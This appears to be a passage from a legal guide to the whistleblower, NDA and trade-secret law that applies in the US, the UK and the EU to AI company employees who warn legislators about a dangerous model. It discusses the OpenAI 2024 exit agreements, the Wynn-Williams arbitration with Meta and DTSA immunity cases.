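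The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but AI staff in New York can still use section 740, because the Act provides that it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York as lacking whistleblower provisions entirely, which is true only of the RAISE Act.

The RAISE Act should even strengthen an employee's protection under section 740. From January a large developer will break New York law if it ignores its published safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An employee who tells a legislator about such a breach will be reporting a violation of law, so she will no longer have to rely on the danger category alone. The RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations of its own rules. An employer might cite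 that against her, but she would be suing for retaliation under section 740.

Illinois's AI law goes further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the act, signed in July 2026 and also in force from January, creates whistleblower protections and confidential reporting channels. The act provides for an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates for the employee. California's SB 53 already requires much the same from large developers, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California. An internal channel does not settle whether the employee may go to a legislator.

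### Which state's law covers remote staff

Employment statutes usually protect people who work in the state, wherever the employer has its headquarters. An engineer who works from home in Brooklyn for a San Francisco company should look first to New York law. Her colleague in Texas may not be protected by New York or California law and would then need to rely on a federal statute. Flying to Albany to testify probably wouldn't give him New York's protection.

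According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's whistleblower law covers only employees whose contracts are governed by California law. A company cannot easily avoid it by writing another state's law into the contract, because another section of the Labor Code generally lets an employee who mainly lives and works in California reject such a clause, unless her own lawyer negotiated it. For an employee who divides her time between two states, the result may depend on where she does most of her work and where the company employs her on paper. She should settle this with a lawyer before the briefing, because New York has a rule on telling a supervisor first and California does not.

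### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against what it called "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The order directed the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI laws and, the Public Press reported, threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that did not comply. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* called the RAISE Act the first major state AI law to pass despite the order. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so these laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

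Congress could override state AI laws directly. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Congress had still not enacted a comprehensive AI framework by 1 September 2026, when the law firm Morrison Foerster published *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*.

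A ban worded that way would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act far more than it would threaten the general employment laws. Section 740 covers employers in all industries, so it is hard to describe as targeting AI development. Section 1102.5 would probably survive as well, but it would lose much of its value to AI staff. If state law no longer required a company to follow its safety framework, an employee who saw the company ignore it would often have no violation to report. New York's danger category is the most durable of the state protections because it does not depend on any AI statute.

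Even without a new federal law, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Secrecy terms in a Pentagon contract might therefore displace the state protection of an engineer working on the project, and she would have to rely on the federal contractor laws.

### British law treats members of Parliament as official recipients

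The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protections to Britain's main employment statute. These protections cover employees, agency staff and many individual contractors from their first day in the job. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters and at the London offices of American developers can normally rely on them.

The worker must reasonably believe that the information she discloses is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, the deliberate concealment of either, and danger to any individual's health or safety. A danger counts even if it breaks no rule and threatens only one person.

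The danger must be real or likely. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" to mean more probable than not. If a tribunal applied that standard to safety, a researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% would struggle to meet it. She could argue that a missing safeguard is endangering people now, since a person can be in danger before injury becomes probable.

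The Act lets ministers list "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, to whom workers may report outside the company. Since 2014 the list has included any member of the House of Commons, for any matter within the remit of another body on the list. The worker does not have to tell her employer first, but she must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, which is a stricter test than for a report to the employer.

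The matter must also match something on the list, which ministers did not write with AI models in mind. A pathogen danger might come under the Health and Safety Executive, whose remit covers risks to the public from people's work. Misuse of personal data would come under the Information Commissioner. A general fear that a model might escape human control has no obvious place on the list.

A briefing that falls outside the list, or one to a member of the House of Lords or a US senator, must meet the rules for wider disclosures. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, and speaking to that person must be reasonable in all the circumstances. She must usually also have raised the matter with her employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably expect retaliation if she did. The Act relaxes the requirement to have raised the matter first or to expect retaliation when the failure is "exceptionally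 serious", which would naturally describe a model that could help start an epidemic.

The Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892 also protects witnesses before parliamentary committees by making it a crime to punish them for giving evidence, unless they gave it in bad faith.

The 1998 Act makes any agreement between worker and employer void so far as it "purports to preclude the worker from making a protected disclosure". That includes settlements that workers sign when they leave. The rest of the agreement remains valid, so a worker who misjudges whether her disclosure qualifies may still breach her contract. The Act also does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, which matters for staff who handle official secrets.

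### EU law points workers to regulators

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. It covers a wider group of people than any of the American laws discussed so far, including contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and colleagues who help the whistleblower. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Before then, it protected AI workers only if their concern fell within another listed field, such as product safety or data protection.

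The directive covers a danger only if it involves a breach of EU law, but under the AI Act many dangers may involve one. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. An engineer in Paris whose company ignored an alarming result from a pathogen test could report a failure to reduce such a risk. She could also report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely. Her case would be harder if the company had not yet put the model on the European market, because the AI Act may not apply to that model.

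The EU whistleblower directive may not protect an employee who briefs a legislator. It protects reports inside the company and reports to "competent authorities", which are bodies that a member state has designated to receive reports and follow them up. Legislators do not normally have that role. The directive also protects reports to "relevant" EU institutions. The European Parliament is an institution, but a single member is not, and the examples in the directive's preamble, such as the European Commission and the EU's anti-fraud office, are bodies that can investigate or regulate. For reports about the most capable models, the natural recipient is the Commission's AI Office, which has run an online channel for whistleblowers since November 2025.

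A worker can sometimes reach legislators through the separate rules on public disclosure. These protect her if she has already reported to an authority and it did not take appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months. They also protect her if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would not deal with it properly. Testimony at a public hearing could qualify. A confidential briefing fits less well, because the directive defines public disclosure as making information available in the public domain. A worker may therefore be better protected when she speaks to a legislator publicly than when she does so in private. Member states may adopt more generous rules, so she should check national law before choosing either.

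The table compares the four places for a worker who wants to approach a legislator directly.

| Place and law | Speaker | Subject | Legislative recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | Congress uncertain; state legislators not listed |
| California, Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | Violations of law | A public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry |
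| New York, Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, state legislatures and elected local bodies, with their members and staff |
| United Kingdom, Public Interest Disclosure Act | Employees, agency staff and many contractors | Listed wrongdoing, or danger to anyone's health or safety | Any member of the House of Commons, for matters on the official list; other legislators under stricter conditions |
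| European Union, Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Usually none for a private briefing; public testimony under certain conditions |

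## Nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements

An engineer in New York who warns a senator's aide about the pathogen-assisting model may face a claim for breach of contract even if she keeps her job. The agreements she signed when she joined may let the company seek damages or a court order to stop her from talking. Leaving doesn't end that risk and may increase it, because companies often ask for the broadest promises when employees leave.

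### What the agreements contain

AI companies rarely publish their staff agreements, so most of the known wording comes from leaks and lawsuits. Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of global public policy, quotes her 2017 severance agreement at length in *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), her lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's parent company. Her agreement and OpenAI's leaked exit papers show how five kinds of clause could affect a briefing.

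- **Confidentiality.** An NDA usually covers almost everything non-public, which would include a failed safety test. The more numbers and documents a worker gives a committee, the more likely she is to breach it.
- **Non-disparagement.** This clause forbids a worker to criticise the employer, even with public facts. Meta's barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity", and a senator is a person.
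- **Return of documents.** Departing staff must hand back company files. Someone who keeps a test report to show a committee may be in breach before she has spoken to anyone.
- **Arbitration.** A private arbitrator, rather than a court, decides disputes about the agreement. Arbitrators can act within days, and often in private.
- **Forfeiture of equity.** Technology companies commonly cancel shares that have not yet vested when someone leaves. Wynn-Williams says her dismissal cost her 13,167 stock units, now worth about $8 million. A clause that lets the company cancel vested shares, which the worker has already earned, is far more unusual and gives the company a hold over her for as long as she owns them.

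Many agreements also contain an exception for reports to the government. An exception that names "Congress" or "legislative bodies" covers briefing a U.S. senator, but if it names only a "government agency", the company can argue that a senator is not one.

### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

In a May 2024 article quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI's termination letters gave staff 60 days to sign.

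Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the open letter on the right to warn, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity. As Piper described it, the agreement would have barred a former employee who signed it from criticizing the company to a Senate aide, just as it barred criticism to a newspaper, and from telling the aide why he was being guarded.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Days later, Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported on leaked documents with the signatures of Altman and other executives. The signatures make his claim that he did not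 know about the provision harder to believe, though they do not prove that he had read it.

The company then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It said it would drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and release people from existing promises unless they were mutual. Kokotajlo's gamble had worked, but Sayidali and colleagues attribute this to media coverage and say the law offered him "scant protection".

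A complaint to the SEC followed in July. Whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair about OpenAI's agreements, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office obtained the letter. As Princeton CITP summarises it, they alleged that the agreements:

1. made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
2. required the company's approval before staff made disclosures to federal authorities;
3. required staff to keep violations confidential;
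4. made workers give up any whistleblower award.

The approval requirement would have interfered most with a confidential briefing. An employee who obeyed it would have had to tell OpenAI she wanted to speak to the government, and the company could have refused permission.

Senator Grassley wrote to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on 1 August 2024. In a later letter to Meta, Grassley (2025) recalled writing out of "deep concern" about restrictive agreements, which he said hinder congressional oversight. OpenAI says it has since corrected its agreements.

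### What developers have promised their staff

The developers' best-known promises mostly predate 2026. In October 2024, OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns. The same month, Anthropic committed in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. It added that any such clause would not stop people from revealing that the clause existed, which OpenAI's agreements had prohibited. Companies revise these policies, so a worker should read the current version alongside her own contract.

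Meta's board told shareholders in 2022 that the company did not require staff to sign non-disparagement clauses "that would prevent them from discussing workplace conduct". Wynn-Williams says she relied on that statement when she decided to speak, but Meta is enforcing the clause she signed in 2017. Her lawyers argue estoppel, the rule that a court may hold someone to a promise on which another person reasonably relied. The argument is respectable, but she has to make it in a lawsuit. A signed letter releasing a named employee, like those OpenAI promised its former staff, is much safer than a statement to shareholders.

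Non-disparagement agreements restrict criticism rather than the disclosure of secrets. An engineer whose company lets her say that its models are dangerous may still have an NDA that covers the test results she would need as evidence.

### Statutes that override a clause

An employee's best defense against a restrictive agreement is a statute whose protections cannot be waived by contract. SOX provides that no agreement can waive its protections, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. The federal contractor laws similarly prohibit waivers. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from using contracts to block the disclosures it protects, and the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar waivers nationally.

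Each of these overrides applies only to disclosures that the statute itself protects. If the engineer works for a listed company and tells a committee about a false statement to shareholders, SOX overrides her NDA for that disclosure. If she also describes the design of an unreleased model because the staff seem interested, SOX doesn't cover that part of the conversation. A disclosure therefore has to meet the same requirements for speaker, subject, recipient and procedure to override the NDA as it does to protect her from being fired.

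Since January 2022, California's Silenced No More Act has voided any term in a separation agreement that prohibits "the disclosure of information about unlawful acts in the workplace". It protects former employees whether they are speaking to a senator, a state legislator or a friend. It does not help someone reporting a release that is dangerous but lawful. Wynn-Williams relies on this Act too, though Meta can reply that she signed her agreement more than four years before it took effect.

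She also relies on the National Labor Relations Act, which protects workers who act together over their working conditions, and cites a 2024 labour board decision about Meta. Because the law excludes supervisors, she stresses in her complaint that she could not hire or fire anyone on her own authority. A research engineer who manages nobody could more easily show that she isn't a supervisor, but she would still need to connect her concern to working conditions, which is difficult if the danger is to the public.

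### The public-policy doctrine

Where no statute overrides a clause, a court can still refuse to enforce it on public policy grounds. The usual test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow. Under that test, a clause is unenforceable if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in holding people to their promises. In favor of enforcement, the court considers what the parties could fairly expect and what they would lose if the clause were not enforced. Against it, the court considers how strong the policy is, what legislation or earlier decisions support it, and how far refusing to enforce the clause would advance it.

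In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court in Boston applied this kind of balancing to a drug company's settlements with employees. The settlements barred employees from helping the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which was investigating sexual harassment at the company. The court upheld an order that stopped Astra from enforcing the ban, because the commission could hardly investigate if the company had paid the witnesses to stay silent.

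The Ninth Circuit was much less sympathetic in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011). An employee who suspected fraud on the government had copied tens of thousands of pages, many of them unrelated to it. The court enforced her confidentiality agreement but left open whether it would excuse someone who took only what she reasonably needed.

Neither case involved a legislator. The engineer could argue that a committee is in the same position as the commission in *Astra*, since it can't oversee an industry whose staff are barred from speaking to it. She could add that SOX and the contractor laws name Congress as a recipient, which suggests a settled policy in favour of such reports. The company would reply that Congress chose particular subjects in those laws and has not yet chosen AI risk. That is a serious reply because judges are wary of inventing public policy. Either side could cite an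 unpassed bill to protect AI workers as evidence.

An employee would learn whether a court would enforce her agreement only after the company had sued her. Her chances would depend heavily on what she disclosed and how much. A private warning that names the failed safeguard and gives the release date does the company little harm that it can legitimately complain about, while handing over the full training documentation does it great harm and adds little to the warning. She should also have a better chance against a non-disparagement clause than against an NDA, because a company's interest in avoiding criticism is weaker than its interest in protecting secrets.

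### SEC Rule 21F-17

Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement against such a person, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The rule applies to both private and listed companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges over separation agreements that required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards.

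Wynn-Williams challenges a comparable term in her own agreement, which barred her from recovering "any monetary benefit" from a claim that a government agency brought on her behalf. She argues that the term discourages reports to the SEC and so violates the rule.

However, the rule does not mention Congress, so an agreement could forbid staff to speak to a senator and still comply, as long as it let them speak freely to the SEC. A worker concerned about securities fraud can report it to the SEC even if her contract forbids it. The pathogen engineer has no securities violation to report, so the rule does not help her.

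### Privileges for statements to a legislature

States generally protect legislative witnesses from defamation claims over relevant testimony. California's Civil Code section 47 privileges statements made in a "legislative proceeding", and that privilege also defeats many other tort claims. An informal call to an aide may not count as part of a proceeding, particularly if no committee has taken up the subject.

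The privilege is a weaker defense against contract claims. In *Wentland v. Wass* (2005), a California appeals court held that it blocks a contract claim only when that would serve the privilege's purpose, and the court let a claim over a confidentiality promise proceed. That dispute concerned statements in litigation, so a legislative witness could argue that her case is different because lawmakers need candid evidence. The company would say that she had accepted payment in exchange for giving up her right to provide that evidence voluntarily.

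California also has an "anti-SLAPP" law, which lets a defendant ask a court to throw out a weak claim early if the claim arises from speech on a public issue, including statements to a legislature. The law can apply to contract claims, though the state's supreme court has suggested that someone who validly promised not to speak may have given up its protection. A state appeals court has also held that the procedure does not apply to claims in arbitration, where many technology companies would bring them.

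### What a subpoena changes

A subpoena greatly improves the worker's position under her contract. A court is very unlikely to award damages against her for obeying an order that she could go to prison for defying, and most NDAs make an exception for disclosures the law requires. Some of those exceptions oblige her to notify the company first, which gives it time to prepare. But the company will struggle to block the subpoena, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that the Speech or Debate Clause generally protects committees from lawsuits to block their subpoenas.

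The subpoena covers only the answers and documents the committee demands, not the earlier phone call in which the worker explained what to ask for. A committee will rarely compel a witness without some idea of what she knows, so she may have to speak to staff before a subpoena covers her. She can reduce the problem by telling them at first only what her job was, which subject she can speak about, and that she has an NDA.

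A committee can also ask the company to release an employee from her confidentiality agreement. In April 1994 a House subcommittee pressed Philip Morris to release a former researcher, Victor DeNoble, from an agreement that had kept him from discussing his work on nicotine. The company agreed during the hearing, and he testified two weeks later. An AI company could refuse such a request, but it would be refusing the legislators who regulate it.

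### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Wynn-Williams reported Meta to the SEC in April 2024 and published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta began arbitration under the non-disparagement clause four days before publication. An emergency arbitrator ruled on 12 March, after a hearing that Wynn-Williams did not attend. She says Meta sent notice to an old email address that it knew she no longer used. According to KQED, the arbitrator found that Meta "has established a likelihood of success on the merits" of its contract claim.

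The order barred her from criticizing Meta to anyone, promoting the book or repeating earlier criticism, and required her to retract past criticism where she could. It applied whether or not she believed her statements were true. It did not stop the publisher, which had signed nothing, from selling the book.

The order did not expressly forbid testimony to Congress. It kept the exceptions in her severance agreement, including one for agencies that enforce the law. Her lawyers argued that legislators fell outside that exception, according to CNN. The lawyers said the order was preventing her from answering requests from members of Congress and the British and European parliaments.

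She asked the arbitrator to lift the order, and on 31 March he refused. By her account, he suggested that she "is not permitted to engage in informal discussions with legislators", because they or their aides might promote the book by "parroting" it. That reasoning is troubling for anyone planning a private briefing, because legislators often speak in public and might repeat almost any criticism a worker shares with them. His remark does not bind courts or other arbitrators, but it shows how one decision-maker read a clause with no exception for Congress.

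Nine days later she testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Tech Policy Press reported that she had accepted an invitation and told the senators, "This may be the last time that I'm allowed to speak." Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025) reported that she accused Meta's executives of undermining national security to win business in China, and that the company called the accusation false. Meta declined to comment when a reporter asked whether it would seek sanctions over the testimony.

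The sanctions requests that her complaint describes concern public events, not the hearing. In March 2026 Meta asked the arbitrator for $1,500 for each alleged violation of the order, plus legal fees and her income from the events. In the main arbitration it is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the agreement. In May she sat silently on a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales, and Meta asked for further sanctions over it. She says Meta argued that her silence drew attention to the book and that the other panellists were critics of the company.

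In June she asked a federal court in California to cancel the order. Some of her arguments would not help an AI worker with a purely technical concern. For instance, the memoir includes allegations of sexual harassment, and a 2022 federal law lets people who make such allegations reject arbitration. No similar law yet exists for warnings about AI.

The First Amendment restricts the government rather than companies, and the Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that it did not bar a damages claim against newspapers that broke a promise of confidentiality. Wynn-Williams argues that an order silencing someone in advance is different, especially when nobody has ruled that any passage in her book is disparaging. If she wins on that point, companies could find it harder to get such orders, though they might still sue for damages.

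Meta says she broke her agreement and wrote a book full of inaccuracies (Fortune, 2026). According to her own complaint, the agreement offered her a significant cash payment. The payment helps Meta if a court weighs enforcing the agreement against public policy, because the court will consider what each side fairly expected from the bargain.

Congress has responded on her behalf, but slowly. Grassley wrote to Meta within a week of her testimony. In July 2026 Josh Hawley, who had chaired the hearing, demanded Meta's arbitration papers and a list of everyone it had pursued over such clauses since 2016. *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026) adds that his subcommittee is investigating whether anyone obstructed its inquiry, which can be a federal crime. Even a successful investigation would not cancel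 the order. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described her as still under it on 4 December 2026, almost twenty months after she testified.

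## Trade secrets and company documents

Meta is pursuing Sarah Wynn-Williams over a promise not to criticise the company. An engineer who briefs a committee about a dangerous model may face a different claim, that she disclosed a trade secret. Her employer can bring this claim alongside a contract claim. Trade secret law has its own exceptions, but many warnings about AI fall outside the main federal one.

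### Which facts about a model are trade secrets

Under federal law, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, even if it exists only in someone's head. For it to qualify, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must be valuable because others who could profit from it do not know it.

A model's unpublished weights easily pass both tests, since a rival with a copy would not have to pay for the training. Most unpublished training methods pass too. A model's test results are harder to classify. A detailed record of which safeguards the company tried, and how each one failed, could save a rival months of work. Knowing only that the model helps people make a pathogen would save a rival very little, and the company wants to hide that fact mainly from customers, investors and officials.

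Graves and Katyal argue in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (2021) that companies increasingly label embarrassing information a trade secret when it has little to do with competition, and that some of it does not meet the legal definition. A court should be reluctant to accept a company's argument that news of a failed test is a trade secret because a rival's sales staff would profit from it. That reasoning would turn every hidden defect into a trade secret.

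The engineer may have to wait a long time for a ruling on this point because judges often assume at the start of a case that the information is secret. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that confidentiality agreements alone may count as reasonable measures at that stage, and nearly every AI company has such agreements.

### Civil and criminal liability

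The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who "misappropriates" it. Misappropriation can mean acquiring the secret through improper means, such as theft or bribery, or disclosing it without consent despite a duty to keep it confidential. An engineer who learned the secret honestly at work could still be liable for disclosing it.

A court can order an employee to stop disclosing trade secrets. It can also award the company its actual losses plus any unjust gain, or a reasonable royalty instead. If she acted wilfully and maliciously, it can award up to twice that amount on top and make her pay the company's legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, it can have officers seize the material before hearing her side. A private briefing that stays private may cause the company little measurable loss, so the order to stop is probably the greater threat to her.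 Most states have similar laws, and companies usually sue under both state and federal law.

Stealing trade secrets is a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1832, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the accused intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. An engineer who sends a test report to a Senate committee because she fears an epidemic has no economic aim. Her legal risk would be much greater if she also showed the report to a rival company that had offered her a job. Civil servants are also subject to 18 U.S.C. § 1905.

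Section 1831 punishes anyone who takes or passes on a trade secret intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, even without an economic motive. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. An engineer in San Francisco who wants to warn a British member of Parliament should therefore leave company secrets out of the warning.

### The immunity, phrase by phrase

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 includes an immunity based on a draft of *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017) by Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley. Menell proposed letting workers show trade secrets to trusted intermediaries so that the government could investigate wrongdoing without competitors learning the secrets.

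Under section 1833(b), nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets three conditions:

1. The speaker makes it "in confidence".
2. It goes to a federal, state or local "government official", directly or indirectly, or to "an attorney".
3. She makes it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

The statute does not define "in confidence". A private meeting should qualify, but public testimony or a memo copied to a reporter would not. Before sharing anything, the engineer should state in writing that she is speaking in confidence and ask the staff to confirm it. If the staff later published the secret against her wishes, she should keep the immunity, because it depends on how she made the disclosure. Her case would be weaker if she had known beforehand that they planned to publish.

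An employee's own lawyer is the safest recipient, since lawyers must keep their clients' confidences. The lawyer can also pass the information to an official, because the immunity covers indirect disclosures.

### Whether a legislator is a "government official"

A senator is a federal official in any ordinary sense. Before 2016, the section exempted reports to a government body only if that body had "lawful authority with respect to that violation", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Congress dropped those words, so a legislator's lack of power to prosecute should not count against the engineer.

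The company would point to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016), which at one point describes the immunity as protecting disclosures "to law enforcement". It could also cite Menell's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), which explains that the immunity is safe for companies because the officials who receive secrets have a legal duty to protect them. Legislators have no comparable duty, and the Speech or Debate Clause shields them if they reveal a secret in a hearing.

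The engineer has the better argument that a member of Congress is covered, since the law uses the term "government official" and the committee's summary of the section repeats it without narrowing it. An aide is less obviously an "official", so the engineer should address her memo to the senator. Handing it to an aide is then an indirect disclosure to the senator.

She may have another argument if the aide is a lawyer, as many committee staff are. The immunity covers disclosures to "an attorney", while a neighbouring paragraph about lawsuits refers to "the attorney of the individual". Read literally, "an attorney" includes a committee's lawyer. But a judge might well decide that Congress meant only lawyers who owe the worker confidentiality, so the argument is best kept as a fallback.

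### Dangers that break no law

The third condition causes the most trouble for AI staff. If the company may lawfully release the pathogen-assisting model, the engineer has no "suspected violation of law" to report, even if the model could harm many people. New York's section 740 or the federal contractor laws might bar the company from firing her for the same briefing, but she could still lose a trade secret case.

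The employee only needs to suspect a violation, and it can be a violation of state law. For example, a large developer violates California's SB 53 if it fails to follow its published safety framework.

The word "solely" creates a second difficulty if the engineer uses one memo to report a violation and to urge the senator to support a licensing bill. The company could argue that she disclosed its secrets partly to influence legislation. She can avoid this argument by putting her policy views in a separate document that contains no secrets.

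Without the immunity, the engineer could still argue that the information was never a trade secret. She could also rely on an older privilege under which courts sometimes excuse disclosures in the public interest. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a summary of the law that judges often consult, gives public health and safety as an example of what may qualify. That example fits her case well, but the outcome depends on the information, her purpose and how she obtained it. Menell argued for a statutory immunity because workers could not predict how courts would apply this privilege.

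### How courts have applied the immunity

The first reported decision on the immunity went against the employee. Timothy Loftus was a director at the insurer Unum, whose lawyers interviewed him in September 2016 about its claims practices. Over the next eight days, surveillance cameras recorded him leaving with boxes and shopping bags of documents, and then with his company laptop. He gave the documents to his lawyer and claimed the immunity when Unum sued.

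In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's suit against Loftus because the judge could not tell which documents he had taken, whether he had given all of them to his lawyer, or what else he might do with them. The court ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court, destroy their copies and show nothing to any third party without permission. Under a similar order, an AI worker could not give the documents to a legislative committee without permission.

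Menell thinks the court defeated the purpose of the immunity, which was to spare whistleblowers an expensive lawsuit. He would require the company to produce concrete evidence that the employee had shared secrets improperly. That rule would be fairer, but it would not have solved all of Loftus's problems. The judge based the order on conversion, the wrongful taking of someone else's property, and the immunity provision does not mention conversion. Loftus also had not made clear which violation of law he suspected.

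Michael Pircio was more successful. He worked for Clearsulting, a firm that helped the Ohio energy company FirstEnergy with its financial controls. In July 2020 prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a corruption case involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files and gave them to his lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. Both companies sued him.

In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio dismissed the trade secret claims. The judge rejected as speculation the companies' argument that later evidence might reveal another motive. Even impure motives would not have mattered, because nobody had alleged that Pircio gave the files to anyone except his lawyer and, through the lawyer, the government. The judge also rejected the argument that Pircio lost immunity by looking at files he did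 not need for his work.

Much of the difference between the Pircio and Loftus cases came from a letter. When Clearsulting demanded that Pircio delete any confidential information he had taken, Pircio's lawyer replied the next day that Pircio had shared it only with counsel and, through counsel, with government officials. The companies attached the letter to their own complaint, so the judge could rely on it immediately. The judge in Loftus's case had no equally clear account.

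Other rulings confirm that timing and clarity matter:

- In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a Pennsylvania court dismissed a claim against an employee who was already suing the company and had disclosed the documents in that lawsuit. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) observes that the immunity is easier to use once the employee has sued. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggests that Loftus might have won if he had first filed an answer giving his side.
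- In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), a California court let the company's claim continue because it could not tell whether the employee had complained to a state agency in confidence.
- In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), a Utah court protected disclosures to a lawyer and the Justice Department. It did not protect the alleged use of the same information to win patients and encourage malpractice claims.

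None of these cases involved a legislator.

### Contract claims and the missing notice

The immunity applies to "trade secret law" and does not mention contracts, so a company that cannot sue the engineer for misappropriation may still sue her for breaching her NDA. She would then need to rely on one of the overriding statutes or the public-policy doctrine.

Her contract may help her. Any agreement about confidential information that an employer signs or updates after 11 May 2016 must give notice of the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations. This includes agreements with contractors and consultants. The judge held that because Pircio's contract included the immunity, Clearsulting could not sue him for breach of contract over conduct that the immunity protected, but left the rest of the contract claim to the state courts.

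An employer that omits the notice can still sue, but under the DTSA it cannot recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from an employee who never received the notice. The employee has the immunity whether or not she received it. She may be better off if the employer did include the notice, because it could defeat a contract claim, while its absence only reduces what she might have to pay.

### Taking documents

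Copying in bulk can go badly, as it did for Mary Cafasso, the General Dynamics employee whose confidentiality agreement the Ninth Circuit enforced in 2011. Shortly before she left, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of files, choosing them by folder and file name without opening any documents. She testified that when something looked relevant, "I just grabbed the whole folder". The files included legally privileged messages, other companies' trade secrets and at least one patent application under a government secrecy order.

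Cafasso said she had been giving information to government investigators. The court said this did not explain why she took so much. It said a whistleblower seeking any exception would have to justify what she took, and it upheld an order that Cafasso pay part of the company's legal fees. The decision came five years before the DTSA immunity, but a court could still follow it today because it concerned a contract.

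A worker who takes documents more selectively may get more sympathy. Charles Erhart, who worked at the bank BofI, took confidential files and gave some to federal regulators. According to the employment law firm Littler, the court accepted that whistleblowers often need documents to support their allegations, and held that public policy permitted the disclosures to regulators. The court said such questions should be considered document by document. Erhart had also emailed his mother a spreadsheet of customers' Social Security numbers, according to Orrick's *Whistleblower's Ability to Breach Confidentiality Agreement* (2017), and that is much harder to justify.

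An AI worker can reduce her risk through three choices.

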